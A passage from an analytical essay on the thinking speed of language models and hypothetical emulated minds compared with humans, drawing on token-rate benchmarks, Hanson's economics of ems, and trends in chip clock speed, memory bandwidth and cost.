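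| 176 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as sold | 32 | the same |
| 681 | K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | the same |
| 848 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one user on a rack | none | EconoTimes, November 2026 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | none | Xiaomi, June 2026 |
| 1,663 | Celeris-1 | none | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |

The fastest systems are more than 30 times as fast as Erdil's estimate, but the highest-scoring models are only about twice as fast. Erdil had noticed that better models tend to take longer per token, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. Speed can still improve quickly when engineers work on it alone. The rack that produced 848 tokens per second for one user had produced 596 about a month earlier.

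### Comparing tokens with human words

Calculating a speedup factor from a token rate requires knowing how much human thinking a token represents, and there is no agreed answer. Even the number of words per token is uncertain. Erdil equated 50 tokens with about 20 words, or 0.4 words per token, while a common rule of thumb for English prose is 0.75. At these ratios, Claude Fable 5.2's 103 tokens per second is between 41 and 77 words per second.

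The human rate depends on the activity. Erdil supposed that someone typing quickly writes one word per second, and Zheng and Meister's expert typist types two. At one bit per character and five characters per word, Zheng and Meister's other figures convert to about 2.6 words per second for listening and 5.6 to 9 for reading. A listener can go no faster than the speaker, so 2.6 also serves as a rate for ordinary speech.

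| Human activity | Words per second | Speedup of Fable 5.2 at 0.4 words per token | At 0.75 words per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick typing (Erdil) | 1 | 41 | 77 |
| Expert typing | 2 | 21 | 39 |
| Speaking | 2.6 | 16 | 30 |
| Reading | 5.6 to 9 | 5 to 7 | 9 to 14 |

Inner speech would be a more natural comparison for a model's reasoning, but it is hard to time because nobody else can hear it, and some thinking may not use words at all. If inner speech runs at the pace of ordinary speech, the model is 16 to 30 times faster. If people silently use only a tenth of the words they would say aloud, their inner speech is equivalent to 26 words per second, and the model is only about two or three times faster.

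The comparison also assumes that a person and a model need the same number of words to reach the same conclusion. A model that writes ten times as fast but needs ten times as many words finishes no sooner. The ratio can also be much larger for tasks other than writing. Erdil noted that computers beat people by ten or more orders of magnitude at multiplying 32-bit numbers, but by only about 1.3 orders of magnitude at producing text.

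### How long a whole task takes

Most leading models now reason before they answer, and the user sees little or none of that reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds to begin its answer at maximum effort but only 4.7 seconds at low effort. Its token rates were similar, at 97 and 80 per second, so almost all of the difference came from the amount of reasoning. At 97 tokens per second, the model could generate about 62,000 hidden tokens in 644 seconds. The answer of about 500 tokens took around five more seconds. The model's index score rose from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum effort.

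If the wait before an answer is counted, a language model can be slower than an expert typist. Claude Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to start answering at maximum effort. If it then wrote 500 tokens, it would deliver 200 to 375 words in just under four minutes, or 0.8 to 1.6 words per second. A person would usually have to think before typing too, so a fair test would time both on the same problem.

Long inputs add a further delay. The research group Epoch AI measured how long models take to produce their first token as the input grows. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the wait grew more than proportionally with input length, while the pattern for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 was very different. A model therefore doesn't have a single reading speed that holds for both short and long documents.

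Artificial Analysis also reports how long models spend on each task in its index. Claude Fable 5.2 needed 44 minutes at maximum effort, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models. At its measured speed, it could write about 270,000 tokens in that time. That is over 100,000 words, which would take an expert typist about 15 hours. But a person might need only a few pages of notes to do the same task, so the speedup is unknown without human times for these tasks.

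Using fewer tokens can matter as much as producing them faster. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 14 minutes per task, about a third of Fable 5.2's time, and scored only three points lower. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have most of the best scores for a given number of output tokens.

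Artificial Analysis describes its times per task as inference time, the time a model spends computing, so they may leave out time spent waiting for web pages and other programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives times for whole tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. OpenAI says the newer model can do many time-consuming everyday jobs, such as booking appointments, faster than the user can. Timing a job of that kind is a better test of speed than measuring a token rate, though the result depends partly on how quickly the websites respond.

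### One user's speed and everyone's

A company can use the same chips to answer a few people quickly or many people slowly. This works because the chips can fetch each parameter once and use it for many users, as in Cannell's example of 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model. Suppose that fetching all the parameters takes 10 milliseconds, and that the arithmetic for each user adds 0.1 milliseconds:

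| Users served together | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 ms | 9 | 9,091 |

Going from one user to a hundred halves each user's speed but multiplies the total output by 50. Going from a hundred to a thousand less than doubles the total and cuts each user's speed by more than four fifths. A company that charges by the token would therefore probably choose a number of users between these extremes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fits this pattern, since customers got 176 tokens per second while a single user with a whole rack can get 848, though the two tests may also have used different chips and software.

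Reading speed affects the choice. By Erdil's conversion, someone who reads 5.6 to 9 words per second can take in only 14 to 22 tokens per second. In the example above, a company could serve 400 readers at 20 tokens per second each and sell 60% more tokens than it would at 50. As long as people read everything a model writes, companies have a reason to keep its speed close to human reading speed. Erdil observed that 50 tokens per second was not far from that speed.

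That reason is weaker when nobody reads most of the tokens. People don't read 62,000 tokens of hidden reasoning word by word, and a program can take in a model's output at any speed. The leading models of late 2026 run several times faster than people read, and some companies charge extra for more speed. Anthropic's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Xiaomi charged three times its usual price for about ten times the speed.

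If the prices reflect costs, both fast services run faster than Hanson's "top cheap speed", because their customers pay two or three times as much for the same number of tokens. Paying double may still be worthwhile for a company if an expensive employee would otherwise have to wait for the tokens.

An AI chip engineer who commented on Erdil's post thought the same economics would keep companies from building the fastest possible hardware. Slower systems that share their chips earn more for the same silicon and electricity. The engineer also thought extra speed had little value while models went badly wrong after a few minutes of unsupervised work. That second argument is much weaker now, since models spend longer than that on a typical task in the index.

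### Gwern's case for much faster models

Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, argues that current speeds are a poor guide to how fast models could be. One programming task took the Cerebras system 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern guesses that it could take about 10 milliseconds if engineers combined every available improvement. That is about the time between frames on a virtual-reality headset.

Faster chips would supply only part of this gain. The Cerebras system could have written at most 2,250 tokens in 1,500 milliseconds, and writing that many in 10 milliseconds would require 225,000 tokens per second. Gwern suggests having the model write far fewer tokens instead, using a programming language designed for language models and a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes only a few tokens. Training could also teach the model to do in a few passes what it now reasons out at length.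 Removing parts of the model that contribute little would save more time, as would replacing several layers with one wide layer, which leaves fewer steps to do in sequence. Engineers could also build one model's parameters permanently into a chip and run the chip at very high speed in a bath of coolant.

A model changed in all these ways would probably be less capable. To compensate, Gwern suggests running ten copies in parallel, which adds little delay, and having another model pick the best answer. Gwern expects this to match a model about ten times larger. It helps only if the selecting model can recognise a good answer and the copies don't all make the same mistake. Gwern acknowledges the risk of shared mistakes and suggests training the copies to give varied answers.

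The figure of 10 milliseconds is a guess, and no one has combined all these methods. Some of the gains may overlap, because a model that has already been cut down has less left to remove. But Xiaomi's result shows that two of the methods, lower-precision parameters and predicting several tokens in parallel, work on a very large model. Gwern's general point is that no law of nature ties a human-level AI to human speed, and this doesn't depend on the exact figure.

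Gwern doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program within milliseconds. Competition is the most likely exception. In high-frequency trading, the firm that is a nanosecond faster may win most trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape the other player is forming. In such contests, the advantage comes from being faster than the opponent, so human speed matters only if the opponent is human.

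### Ten to a hundred times human speed

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed agrees fairly well with the token rates. Claude Fable 5.2 writes 16 to 77 times faster than a person types or speaks. That is too slow to match Amodei's other phrase, "hundreds of times faster". Writing 200 times as fast as an expert typist means 400 words per second, or about 1,000 tokens by Erdil's conversion. Xiaomi's system and Celeris-1 have reached that rate, but the leading models have not.

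The outside delays that Amodei allows for limit how much faster thinking can speed up a job. If a job takes a person an hour, including ten minutes of waiting for programs to run, a mind that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 15 minutes, because the 50 minutes of thinking shrink to five but the waiting stays the same. A mind that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in ten and a half minutes. The job always takes at least ten minutes, so no mind can finish it more than six times as fast as the person.

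Waiting could also explain why Amodei describes systems that are hundreds of times faster than people but take only ten actions for each human one. If waiting took up about a tenth of a person's working time, a mind that thought 300 times as fast would be ten times as fast overall. Amodei doesn't give this calculation, and the share of time spent waiting varies widely between jobs. Mathematicians wait very little compared with biologists, who may wait days for cells to grow.

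Total output is as important to Amodei's forecast as individual speed. He expects the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each able to work on a different task. But a million copies at human speed might take as long as one copy to finish a long proof in which every step depends on the one before.

### A starting point or an optimum

Language models became useful at speeds fairly close to our own, considering how wide the range of possible speeds is. This is some evidence that digital minds will start out near human speed. But Erdil calculated the 50 tokens per second from the number of layers in a model and the time a chip needs for an efficient multiplication, not from anything about people or neurons. Different chips or shallower models would have given another result.

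New abilities can also appear first in machines that are slower than people. Around 1997, according to Erdil, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion at about that time, but it needed a supercomputer. The highest-scoring model of November 2026 likewise took more than three times as long per task as the median. When AI first masters a difficult job, it may well be slow at it, and its speed will depend on how much hardware its owner can afford.

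The evidence that human speed is an economic optimum is weaker. Reading speed matters to companies whose customers read everything a model writes, but a growing share of tokens goes to hidden reasoning or to other programs. Some customers already pay extra for speeds far above what anyone can read. It is uncertain how many would pay the full cost, since Xiaomi offered its fastest service for only two weeks, at a promotional price, to approved applicants.

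## An economic model of the speeds emulated minds would choose

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson worked out which speeds buyers would choose if they could run a copied human mind, or "em", at almost any speed. He assumed that ems are cheap to make, that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, and that ems compete for work in markets with little regulation. He then treated speed as a product that costs money to supply and is worth more in some uses than in others. Customers already buy speed when they pay extra for a faster language model.

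### What speed costs

The model assumes, as *Scales* does, that the brain's parallel design keeps the cost of an em nearly proportional to its speed, up to the top cheap speed. Hanson thinks this holds for at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he adds that no amount of money would buy more than perhaps a billion times human speed.

If cost is proportional to speed, running one em at a thousand times human speed costs as much as running a thousand ems at human speed, and produces as much thinking per day. An hour of subjective time therefore costs the same at every speed in the range. Since cost gives no reason to prefer human speed or any other, fairly small practical advantages can determine which speed is chosen.

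Some futurists expected every mind to run as fast as physics allows. *Upload/Download*, a thread on the Extropians' mailing list, contains the argument that quick thinking attracts mates, so rivals would "rapidly push the computational speed to the limit". Hanson had criticized the same idea when Keith Henson proposed it. In Hanson's model, somebody has to pay for the hardware, so extra speed has to be worth what it costs.

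Anthropic and Xiaomi charge more per token for their fast services, which doesn't fit the premise very well. But their prices include profit, and the chips are designed to serve many users at once, so hardware built for ems might fit it better. One critic objected that processors waste more energy the faster they run. A defender replied that an em's owner could add processors instead of running each one faster, since a brain has about a million times as many neurons as a data centre has processors. This is partly right, but the brain simulations described earlier spent much of their time on messages between processors, and adding processors doesn't shorten those delays.

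If an em's cost rises even slightly faster than its speed, the difference compounds over large speedups. Suppose that doubling an em's speed multiplied its cost by 2.14 instead of 2. A thousandfold speedup takes about ten doublings, so it would cost about 2,000 times as much, and each subjective hour would cost twice what it does at human speed. Hanson expects competition to push most wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. With margins that thin, employers would probably run many workers more slowly.

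### The slowest speeds

An em also needs memory to hold the contents of its brain, and it needs the same amount at any speed. Grace explains the consequence with two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but no more memory:

running cost = computing cost at human speed × speedup factor + memory cost

Halving an em's speed nearly halves its cost when most of that cost is computing, but saves almost nothing when most of it is memory. Hanson therefore expects the slowest ems to run at about the speed where the two costs are equal. The table assumes that memory costs one ten-billionth as much as computing at human speed, and it gives costs as multiples of the memory cost.

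| Speedup factor | Computing | Memory | Total | Saved by halving the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 1 | 101 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 1 | 11 | 45% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.5% |

Hanson took the real ratio from AI Impacts' estimates of how much the brain stores and computes, and from current hardware prices. He concluded that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. Grace calculates that a mind at the middle speed would have experienced about a year since the universe began. Her full range is an hour to a thousand years, but the upper figure should be nearly 14,000 years, which is a millionth of the universe's age of nearly 14 billion years.

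The estimate depends on computing and memory prices continuing to fall at similar rates. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the ratio of processing to memory in real machines had been falling steadily. Hanson replied that the reader's own graph showed a fairly constant ratio for sixty years, and that a changing ratio would make the slowest speed harder to estimate but would not eliminate it. If computing prices fell faster than memory prices, memory would become the main cost at a higher speed, so the slowest ems would run faster.

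Another reader thought that guesses with a million-fold margin of error were closer to philosophy than to economics. Hanson asked whether the reader saw nothing between high accuracy and none. Grace reports an even wider range, spanning a factor of 100 million, but even its fastest speed is a million times slower than a person, so the estimate is precise enough to show that human speed is far from the slow end.

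Running very slowly would suit retired ems. Hanson expects ems to become mentally inflexible after a few subjective centuries and to lose their jobs to younger ones. At the middle estimate, the money that runs one em at human speed would support five billion slow retirees. However, these retirees would be exposed to events in the outside world. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two, and calculates that an em at a millionth of human speed would experience one minute in two years. Even if such an em could in principle live forever, it might experience little time before a war or a collapse.

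### Bodies and machines

Within the range of affordable speeds, an em's best speed depends partly on what it controls. Physical systems have natural rhythms, such as the time a limb takes to swing or a machine takes to vibrate. Hanson argues that a controller should react about as quickly as the shortest of these, because a slower controller loses control and a faster one spends money on thinking while it waits.

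Small bodies move faster. Imagine shrinking a person to a thousandth of normal height with the same shape and materials. The force of a muscle depends on its cross-section, so it falls to a millionth, while the weight of the limb falls to a billionth. The limb accelerates a thousand times as hard over a thousandth of the distance, so the movement takes a thousandth of the time. For natural control, then:

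body height = 1.8 metres ÷ speedup factor

An em running at a thousand times human speed would suit a body 1.8 millimetres tall, which Hanson rounds to one millimetre in some places and two in others.

The idea is older than the book. *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992) calculated that a human-shaped body carrying its own brain, built from mechanical computers a few hundred nanometres across, could be as small as just under 7 millimetres and would move about 266 times faster than ours. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) added that such a brain would use about 16 watts, so its owner would glow in air and might prefer to live under water.

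Gravity complicates the rule because it accelerates small and large bodies equally. A leg that swings freely, like a pendulum, speeds up only with the square root of the reduction in size. At a thousandth of human height, it would swing about 32 times as fast, while a leg driven by muscle would move a thousand times as fast. The proportional rule works better for grasping and throwing than for strolling.

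Readers of Overcoming Bias questioned whether ems would want such bodies. A boss might send stern emails without having a body, and engineers might find it easier to make a normal-sized body move faster. Hanson replied that he had predicted the height only for an em that runs at a given speed and wants natural control of its body, and that the relation between height and speed was "based on very basic physics". The reply is fair, but it means that body size explains the speed only of ems with physical jobs, and most of Hanson's ems work in virtual offices.

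### Colleagues, meetings and managers

For office workers, the speed of other minds matters more, because two ems who often talk benefit from running at the same speed. Otherwise one is always waiting. Hanson infers that ems would gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it. An em could visit a faster group by moving temporarily to faster hardware. He also expects the groups to become social classes, with faster groups ranking higher because their members would tend to be richer and hold the senior jobs.

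This argument gives no reason for one of the standard speeds to match human speed. If one group settled at exactly 1,000 times human speed, the slower groups would run at about 125, 16, 2 and 0.25 times human speed. A group would settle at human speed only if people were important enough as customers or colleagues to attract one.

Readers of Overcoming Bias thought that ems of different speeds could exchange written messages, as people already do on social networks, and so would have less need to run at the same speed. One suggested that a fast em could hold a slow conversation in a separate process while the rest of its mind did other things. But Hanson assumed that for a long time nobody would know how to merge two copies of a mind once their experiences had diverged. He agreed that ems would change speed often. Frequent speed changes and written messages would both make the groups less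 distinct than he describes.

Distance limits how fast a group can run. Hanson's rule is that a virtual meeting feels natural while signals take less time than a person takes to react. With a reaction time of a tenth of a second, light can make a round trip to a point 15,000 kilometres away. As with the width of a single mind, this distance shrinks in proportion to speed:

greatest distance = 15,000 kilometres ÷ speedup factor

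Ems at a thousand times human speed can meet naturally if they are within 15 kilometres of one another, about the width of a city. At a million times, they would have to be within 15 metres. *Upload/Download* gives 300 metres for the same speed, which allows a delay of one subjective second each way. By that looser standard, a hollow sphere 300 metres across could house 28 million very fast minds, although it would need about 540 gigawatts even with hardware a thousand times as energy-efficient as the brain. Signal delay alone therefore doesn't rule out a large society at extreme speeds, but the power requirement might.

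Managers gain the most from extra speed. In a talk, Hanson described a company of 256 workers in teams of four, with 64 team leaders. An ordinary hierarchy would need 16 managers above the leaders, 4 above those and 1 at the top, or 21 in all. A single em running 21 times as fast could do all their work at the same cost, with no memos between levels. He similarly argues that one very fast programmer could write a large piece of software alone. Speed also helps in negotiations, where the quicker mind can out-think the other.

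A critic asked why the workers should be slow, since sixteen workers and four team leaders running 16 times as fast would do the same work in the same time with a sixteenth of the memory. Hanson replied that fast ems have to live close together, where space is expensive, and that most tasks bring little reward for finishing much earlier than necessary. The memory saving is also negligible by his own figures, since memory is about a ten-billionth of the total cost at human speed. But a smaller team is easier to coordinate, as the fast manager shows, and his reply doesn't fully answer that point. His argument works best for jobs that need 256 different skills.

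Rest is the other activity that Hanson expects to run fast. An em that works for 12 subjective hours, then sleeps and relaxes for 12 at the same speed, spends half its time resting. If it rests at eight times its working speed, rest takes only a ninth of its time. One reader worried about the quality of a life in which even sleep is under pressure.

### Why about a thousand

*The Age of Em* estimates that most emulated minds would run at between 250 and 4,000 times human speed, which is within a factor of four of a thousand. Two of the considerations behind this estimate work in opposite directions.

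One favours speed. An em spends years learning a job, and the training loses its value if the economy changes before the career is over. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ems would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. If it doubles every month, the sum is:

100 years ÷ 1 month = 1,200

Signal delay favours slower speeds, because an em running much faster than a thousand times human speed could not meet everyone in a city without noticeable pauses. The table shows what each speed would mean for work, meetings and bodies.

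| Speedup factor | Outside time for a century's career | Farthest natural meeting | Matching body height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 15,000 km | 1.8 m |
| 250 | 5 months | 60 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 15 km | 1.8 mm |
| 4,000 | 9 days | 4 km | 0.5 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | 15 m | 0.002 mm |

The limit on distance loosens if ems put up with delays or live in smaller cities. *Variations* suggests that typical speeds may slowly fall during the em era, because signals take longer to cross growing cities.

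The estimated speed of a thousand depends even more on the growth rate. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, partly because today's factories could produce their own mass in goods in about that time, and partly because growth sped up with farming and then again with industry. Two such jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third. If the economy doubled once a year, the same rule would give a speed of 100. At today's rate of one doubling about every fifteen years, it would give about 7.

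Economists and their readers disagreed about the forecast. A review on the economics site Econlib (2016) said the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous", even if one accepts that emulation will work. Under another Econlib (2016) post, a reader defended monthly doubling, arguing that ems need only hardware, electricity, connected buildings and copies of their software. The reader added that politics and organisation would also run a thousand times faster. Builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and for power stations to be connected, however fast the planners think. Hanson doesn't expect fast thinking to raise growth much. He relies mainly on factories that can produce workers as quickly as machines.

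Governments could also override the market. One reader of Hanson's blog expected ems to treat processing power as a basic right and share it equally, since more for one em would mean less for another. In that case everyone might run at the same speed, whatever their job.

### Where human speed has an advantage

The argument about bodies also applies to people. The smaller movable parts of the human body have natural periods of a fraction of a second, and Hanson thinks human reaction times are on the same scale because quicker reactions would help only sometimes and would take too many resources. An em running at a thousand times human speed and controlling a human-sized robot would wait nearly 17 subjective minutes for each one-second movement of the robot's arm. If the em ran at a thousandth of human speed, the robot would fall over before the em noticed it was losing its balance.

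Evidence from other animals supports the general idea, but reflexes slow down much less than in proportion to body length. Heather More of Simon Fraser University, quoted in Save the Elephants' *Not so fast*, found that reflexes take about 17 times longer in the largest land mammals than in the smallest. An elephant is about a million times as heavy as a shrew, so it is roughly a hundred times as long in each dimension.

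More also found that when animals run fast, the delay before a response takes up nearly all the time available for the movement. Much of this delay comes from signals travelling along nerves. A signal takes longer to get from an elephant's spinal cord to its lower leg than from a satellite to the ground. This suggests that a human-sized body could use a controller somewhat faster than a human brain. An em with electronic wiring in place of nerves would get part of that benefit without thinking any faster. The best mental speed for a human-sized robot is probably within a factor of ten of ours, but there is no reason for it to match ours exactly.

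Conversation with people is a second niche. Hanson expects ems who often talk to humans to run near human speed, for the same reason that ems match one another's speeds. In his forecast, this niche is small because humans live on the margins of an economy that ems run for themselves. It could include a large share of the work if people remained the main employers and buyers.

The first ems would face a situation much like that. Hanson argued in 1994 that early uploads would learn most of their jobs by watching and working with colleagues, who would still be mostly human, and would manage processes that people had tuned to their own pace. Hardware that ran uploads much faster might therefore not be worth its cost. As uploads multiplied, groups that agreed on a faster speed would gain an advantage over the rest. *Variations* describes the same sequence, in which the first ems run near human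 speed and ems move early on to a much faster common speed.

Both versions assume that buyers can afford at least human speed from the start. Hanson presumed that running an em at that speed would cost much less than creating and maintaining a person. A reader of his blog doubted this and expected an important period when ems would be technically possible but their computers would cost far more than a human body.

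## Hardware trends and the speed of the first digital minds

Hanson assumed that running an em at human speed would be cheap from the start, and his reader assumed the opposite. Who is right depends on how good the hardware is when someone first works out how to make a digital mind. But some hardware improvements make a single mind faster, while others mainly let its owner run more minds or bigger ones.

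### Clock speed

For decades, each new generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed than the last. This was possible because, as Robert Dennard and colleagues explained in 1974, smaller transistors use less power, so a chip of a given size can hold more of them and switch them faster without getting hotter. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains why this scaling broke down around 2006. A transistor leaks some current and needs a minimum voltage to switch, and neither shrinks in proportion to the transistor's size. Raising the clock speed further would have produced too much heat, so clock speeds levelled off at about 4 GHz.

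Processors passed 1 GHz around 2000, and *Adjusted Objects* (2025) notes that they still run at only a few GHz. If clock speeds had doubled every two years from 4 GHz in 2006, they would now be about 4,000 GHz. Every program, including any digital mind, would run about a thousand times faster without anyone having to divide its work among processors.

Processors have still become somewhat faster at running a single program, because they do more in each cycle. A post on the blog site of ACCU, a programmers' association, plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test and shows that scores kept improving after clock speeds stalled. But most of the extra transistors have gone into working in parallel. GPUs are the extreme case. According to *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025), they take longer over each operation than an ordinary processor but complete far more operations per second.

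### Computation per dollar

The computing power a dollar buys is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that for AI chips it has grown 49% per year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a likely range of 36% to 66% for annual growth. It shows that performance per dollar improved little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but can do about 200 times as much work.

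These figures are peak throughputs from manufacturers' specifications, and real programs often achieve much less. Clock speeds have hardly risen, so newer chips increase throughput mostly by doing more operations at the same time.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold per year, so buyers must also be increasing their spending by about two thirds annually. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips.

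### Memory bandwidth and communication delay

A chip can't use numbers until they arrive from memory or another chip. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can fetch from memory per second) has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has fallen behind too. El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, does about 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only about 540 times as much memory.

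For language models, these improvements matter most. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that fetching a model's parameters for each new token takes longer than the arithmetic. A large model also has to run on several chips, which exchange many small messages. For small messages, the delay before the data arrives matters more than the bandwidth, and adding bandwidth doesn't shorten that delay.

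Improvements in high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, have done little to speed up a single model, as Ma and Patterson's figures show. A first-generation stack, from 2013, held up to 4 gigabytes and could deliver 128 gigabytes per second. A stack from 2026 holds up to 64 gigabytes and delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second. Both numbers have grown 16-fold, so reading the whole stack once still takes about a thirtieth of a second. A model that filled the memory and needed all of it for every token would write about 30 tokens per second on either generation, though the newer model would be 16 times larger.

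Designers can get around this by spreading a model over more stacks and leaving part of each empty, or by using only some of the parameters for each token. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the second method to the processor industry's move to many cores. In both cases, engineers reached a power limit and responded by running only the parts they needed.

| Trend | Recent growth | Growth over 20 years at that rate | Main benefit |
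|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | almost none since about 2006 | about 1 | would speed up any single mind |
| Computation per dollar | 49% per year | 2,900 times | more minds or larger ones |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times every two years | 110 times | faster minds, if they don't also grow |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times every two years | 29 times | faster minds spread over many chips |

Some new designs would do more to let computers run larger models than to make models faster. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory, the kind in memory cards, to give each computer ten times the memory capacity. But reading from flash takes microseconds, while reading from ordinary memory takes a tenth of a microsecond or less. They also propose placing processors directly on top of memory and connecting chips through fewer intermediate links. Both changes would make a single model faster.

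### Many minds or one fast mind

Suppose that a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second to think at human speed, as Erdil estimated for the brain. A machine that does 10²⁰ operations per second has enough capacity for 100,000 such minds:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000

Machines of this size exist. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at just over 10²⁰ operations per second, so 100,000 minds running at human speed would have one chip each. If the work split perfectly across the chips, the owner could instead run a single mind at 100,000 times human speed. Either way, the machine would produce about 274 years of thinking per day.

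The second choice fails because the chips have to wait for one another. The brain takes a step about every 10 milliseconds. At 100,000 times human speed, each step would have to finish in 100 nanoseconds, but a message takes about 500 nanoseconds to cross a modern supercomputer network. Even if the machine did its arithmetic instantly, messages would limit its speed:

| Messages in sequence per step | Time spent on messages | Highest speedup factor |
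|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 microseconds | 20,000 |
| 10 | 5 microseconds | 2,000 |
| 100 | 50 microseconds | 200 |
| 1,000 | 500 microseconds | 20 |

Better networks could shorten the delay, but not by much in a building this large, because light takes half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of optical fibre. A much faster mind would need a more compact machine, which would be harder to cool.

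Work that can't be divided is another obstacle. If a fraction *s* of the work has to run on one chip while the others wait, then *N* chips give a speedup of:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If one part in a thousand of the work can't be divided, 100,000 chips give a speedup of 990. If one part in a hundred can't be divided, the speedup is just under 100. Most of the chips would then add almost no speed, although they could run other minds.

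Splitting a mind into smaller pieces also increases the share of its activity that has to cross between chips. If a brain model is divided into cubes, one per chip, and each cube exchanges signals only with its neighbours, then using a thousand times as many cubes makes each one a tenth as wide. The arithmetic per chip scales with the cube's volume and falls to a thousandth, while the traffic scales with its surface area and falls only to a hundredth. Traffic therefore grows tenfold relative to arithmetic. The long fibres between distant regions of real brains make the problem worse.

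An owner could choose something in between, such as 1,000 minds at 100 times human speed. According to the table, this is possible with up to 200 messages per step. A larger budget can keep increasing the number of minds even after the speed of each one has reached its limit.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, treats the growth of computing mainly as growth in the number of digital minds. He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not it has experiences. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s, though his likely range covers several orders of magnitude. He expects demand to limit the number more than computing power does, and he thinks virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters will probably make up most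 of the total. Minds with those jobs spend their time talking to people, so their owners would gain little by running them much faster than conversation requires.

### The coincidence argument

Nothing in these trends points to human speed. One could therefore argue that a digital mind would start near it only by coincidence, and a simple model shows how large a coincidence it would be. Suppose that the starting speed could lie anywhere within ten orders of magnitude, and that each order of magnitude is equally likely. The speeds within a factor of two of human speed run from half to double, which is a fourfold range:

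log₁₀ 4 ÷ 10 = 0.60 ÷ 10 = 6%

The first digital minds have a 20% chance of starting within a factor of ten of human speed, and a 40% chance of starting within a factor of a hundred. It would not be surprising if they started roughly near human speed, though a very close match would be.

The same argument works in terms of time. If the cost of computing halves every two years and developers spend a fixed amount, the speed they can afford doubles every two years. Going from half of human speed to twice human speed then takes four years, which is 6% of the 66 years needed to cross all ten orders of magnitude. At Epoch AI's faster rate, those four years would shrink to about three and a half.

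The model assumes that cheaper computing translates directly into faster minds. The window would last about six years if a mind's speed depended on memory bandwidth instead, and about eight if it depended on the bandwidth between chips. The chance of landing in the window would still be 6%, because the whole range would also take proportionally longer to cross.

The result also depends on the width of the range, which is hard to justify. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain in real time run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail is necessary. On a machine that does 10²⁰ operations per second, the speedup factor could be anywhere from one ten-billionth to 100,000. If probability is spread evenly over those 15 orders of magnitude, the chance of starting within a factor of two of human speed is 4%. According to Open Philanthropy's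 report on the brain's computing power, a computer also needs memory and bandwidth. These requirements could make the range of possible speeds even wider.

### Why the spread is uneven

Developers have practical reasons for choosing a mind's speed. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would take almost 17 hours to give a one-minute answer, and observing its behavior over a working day would take 11 months. Few people would pay to build such a mind, and anyone who did would find its faults very slowly. If it had to learn from experience as a child does, 20 years of learning would take 20,000 years.

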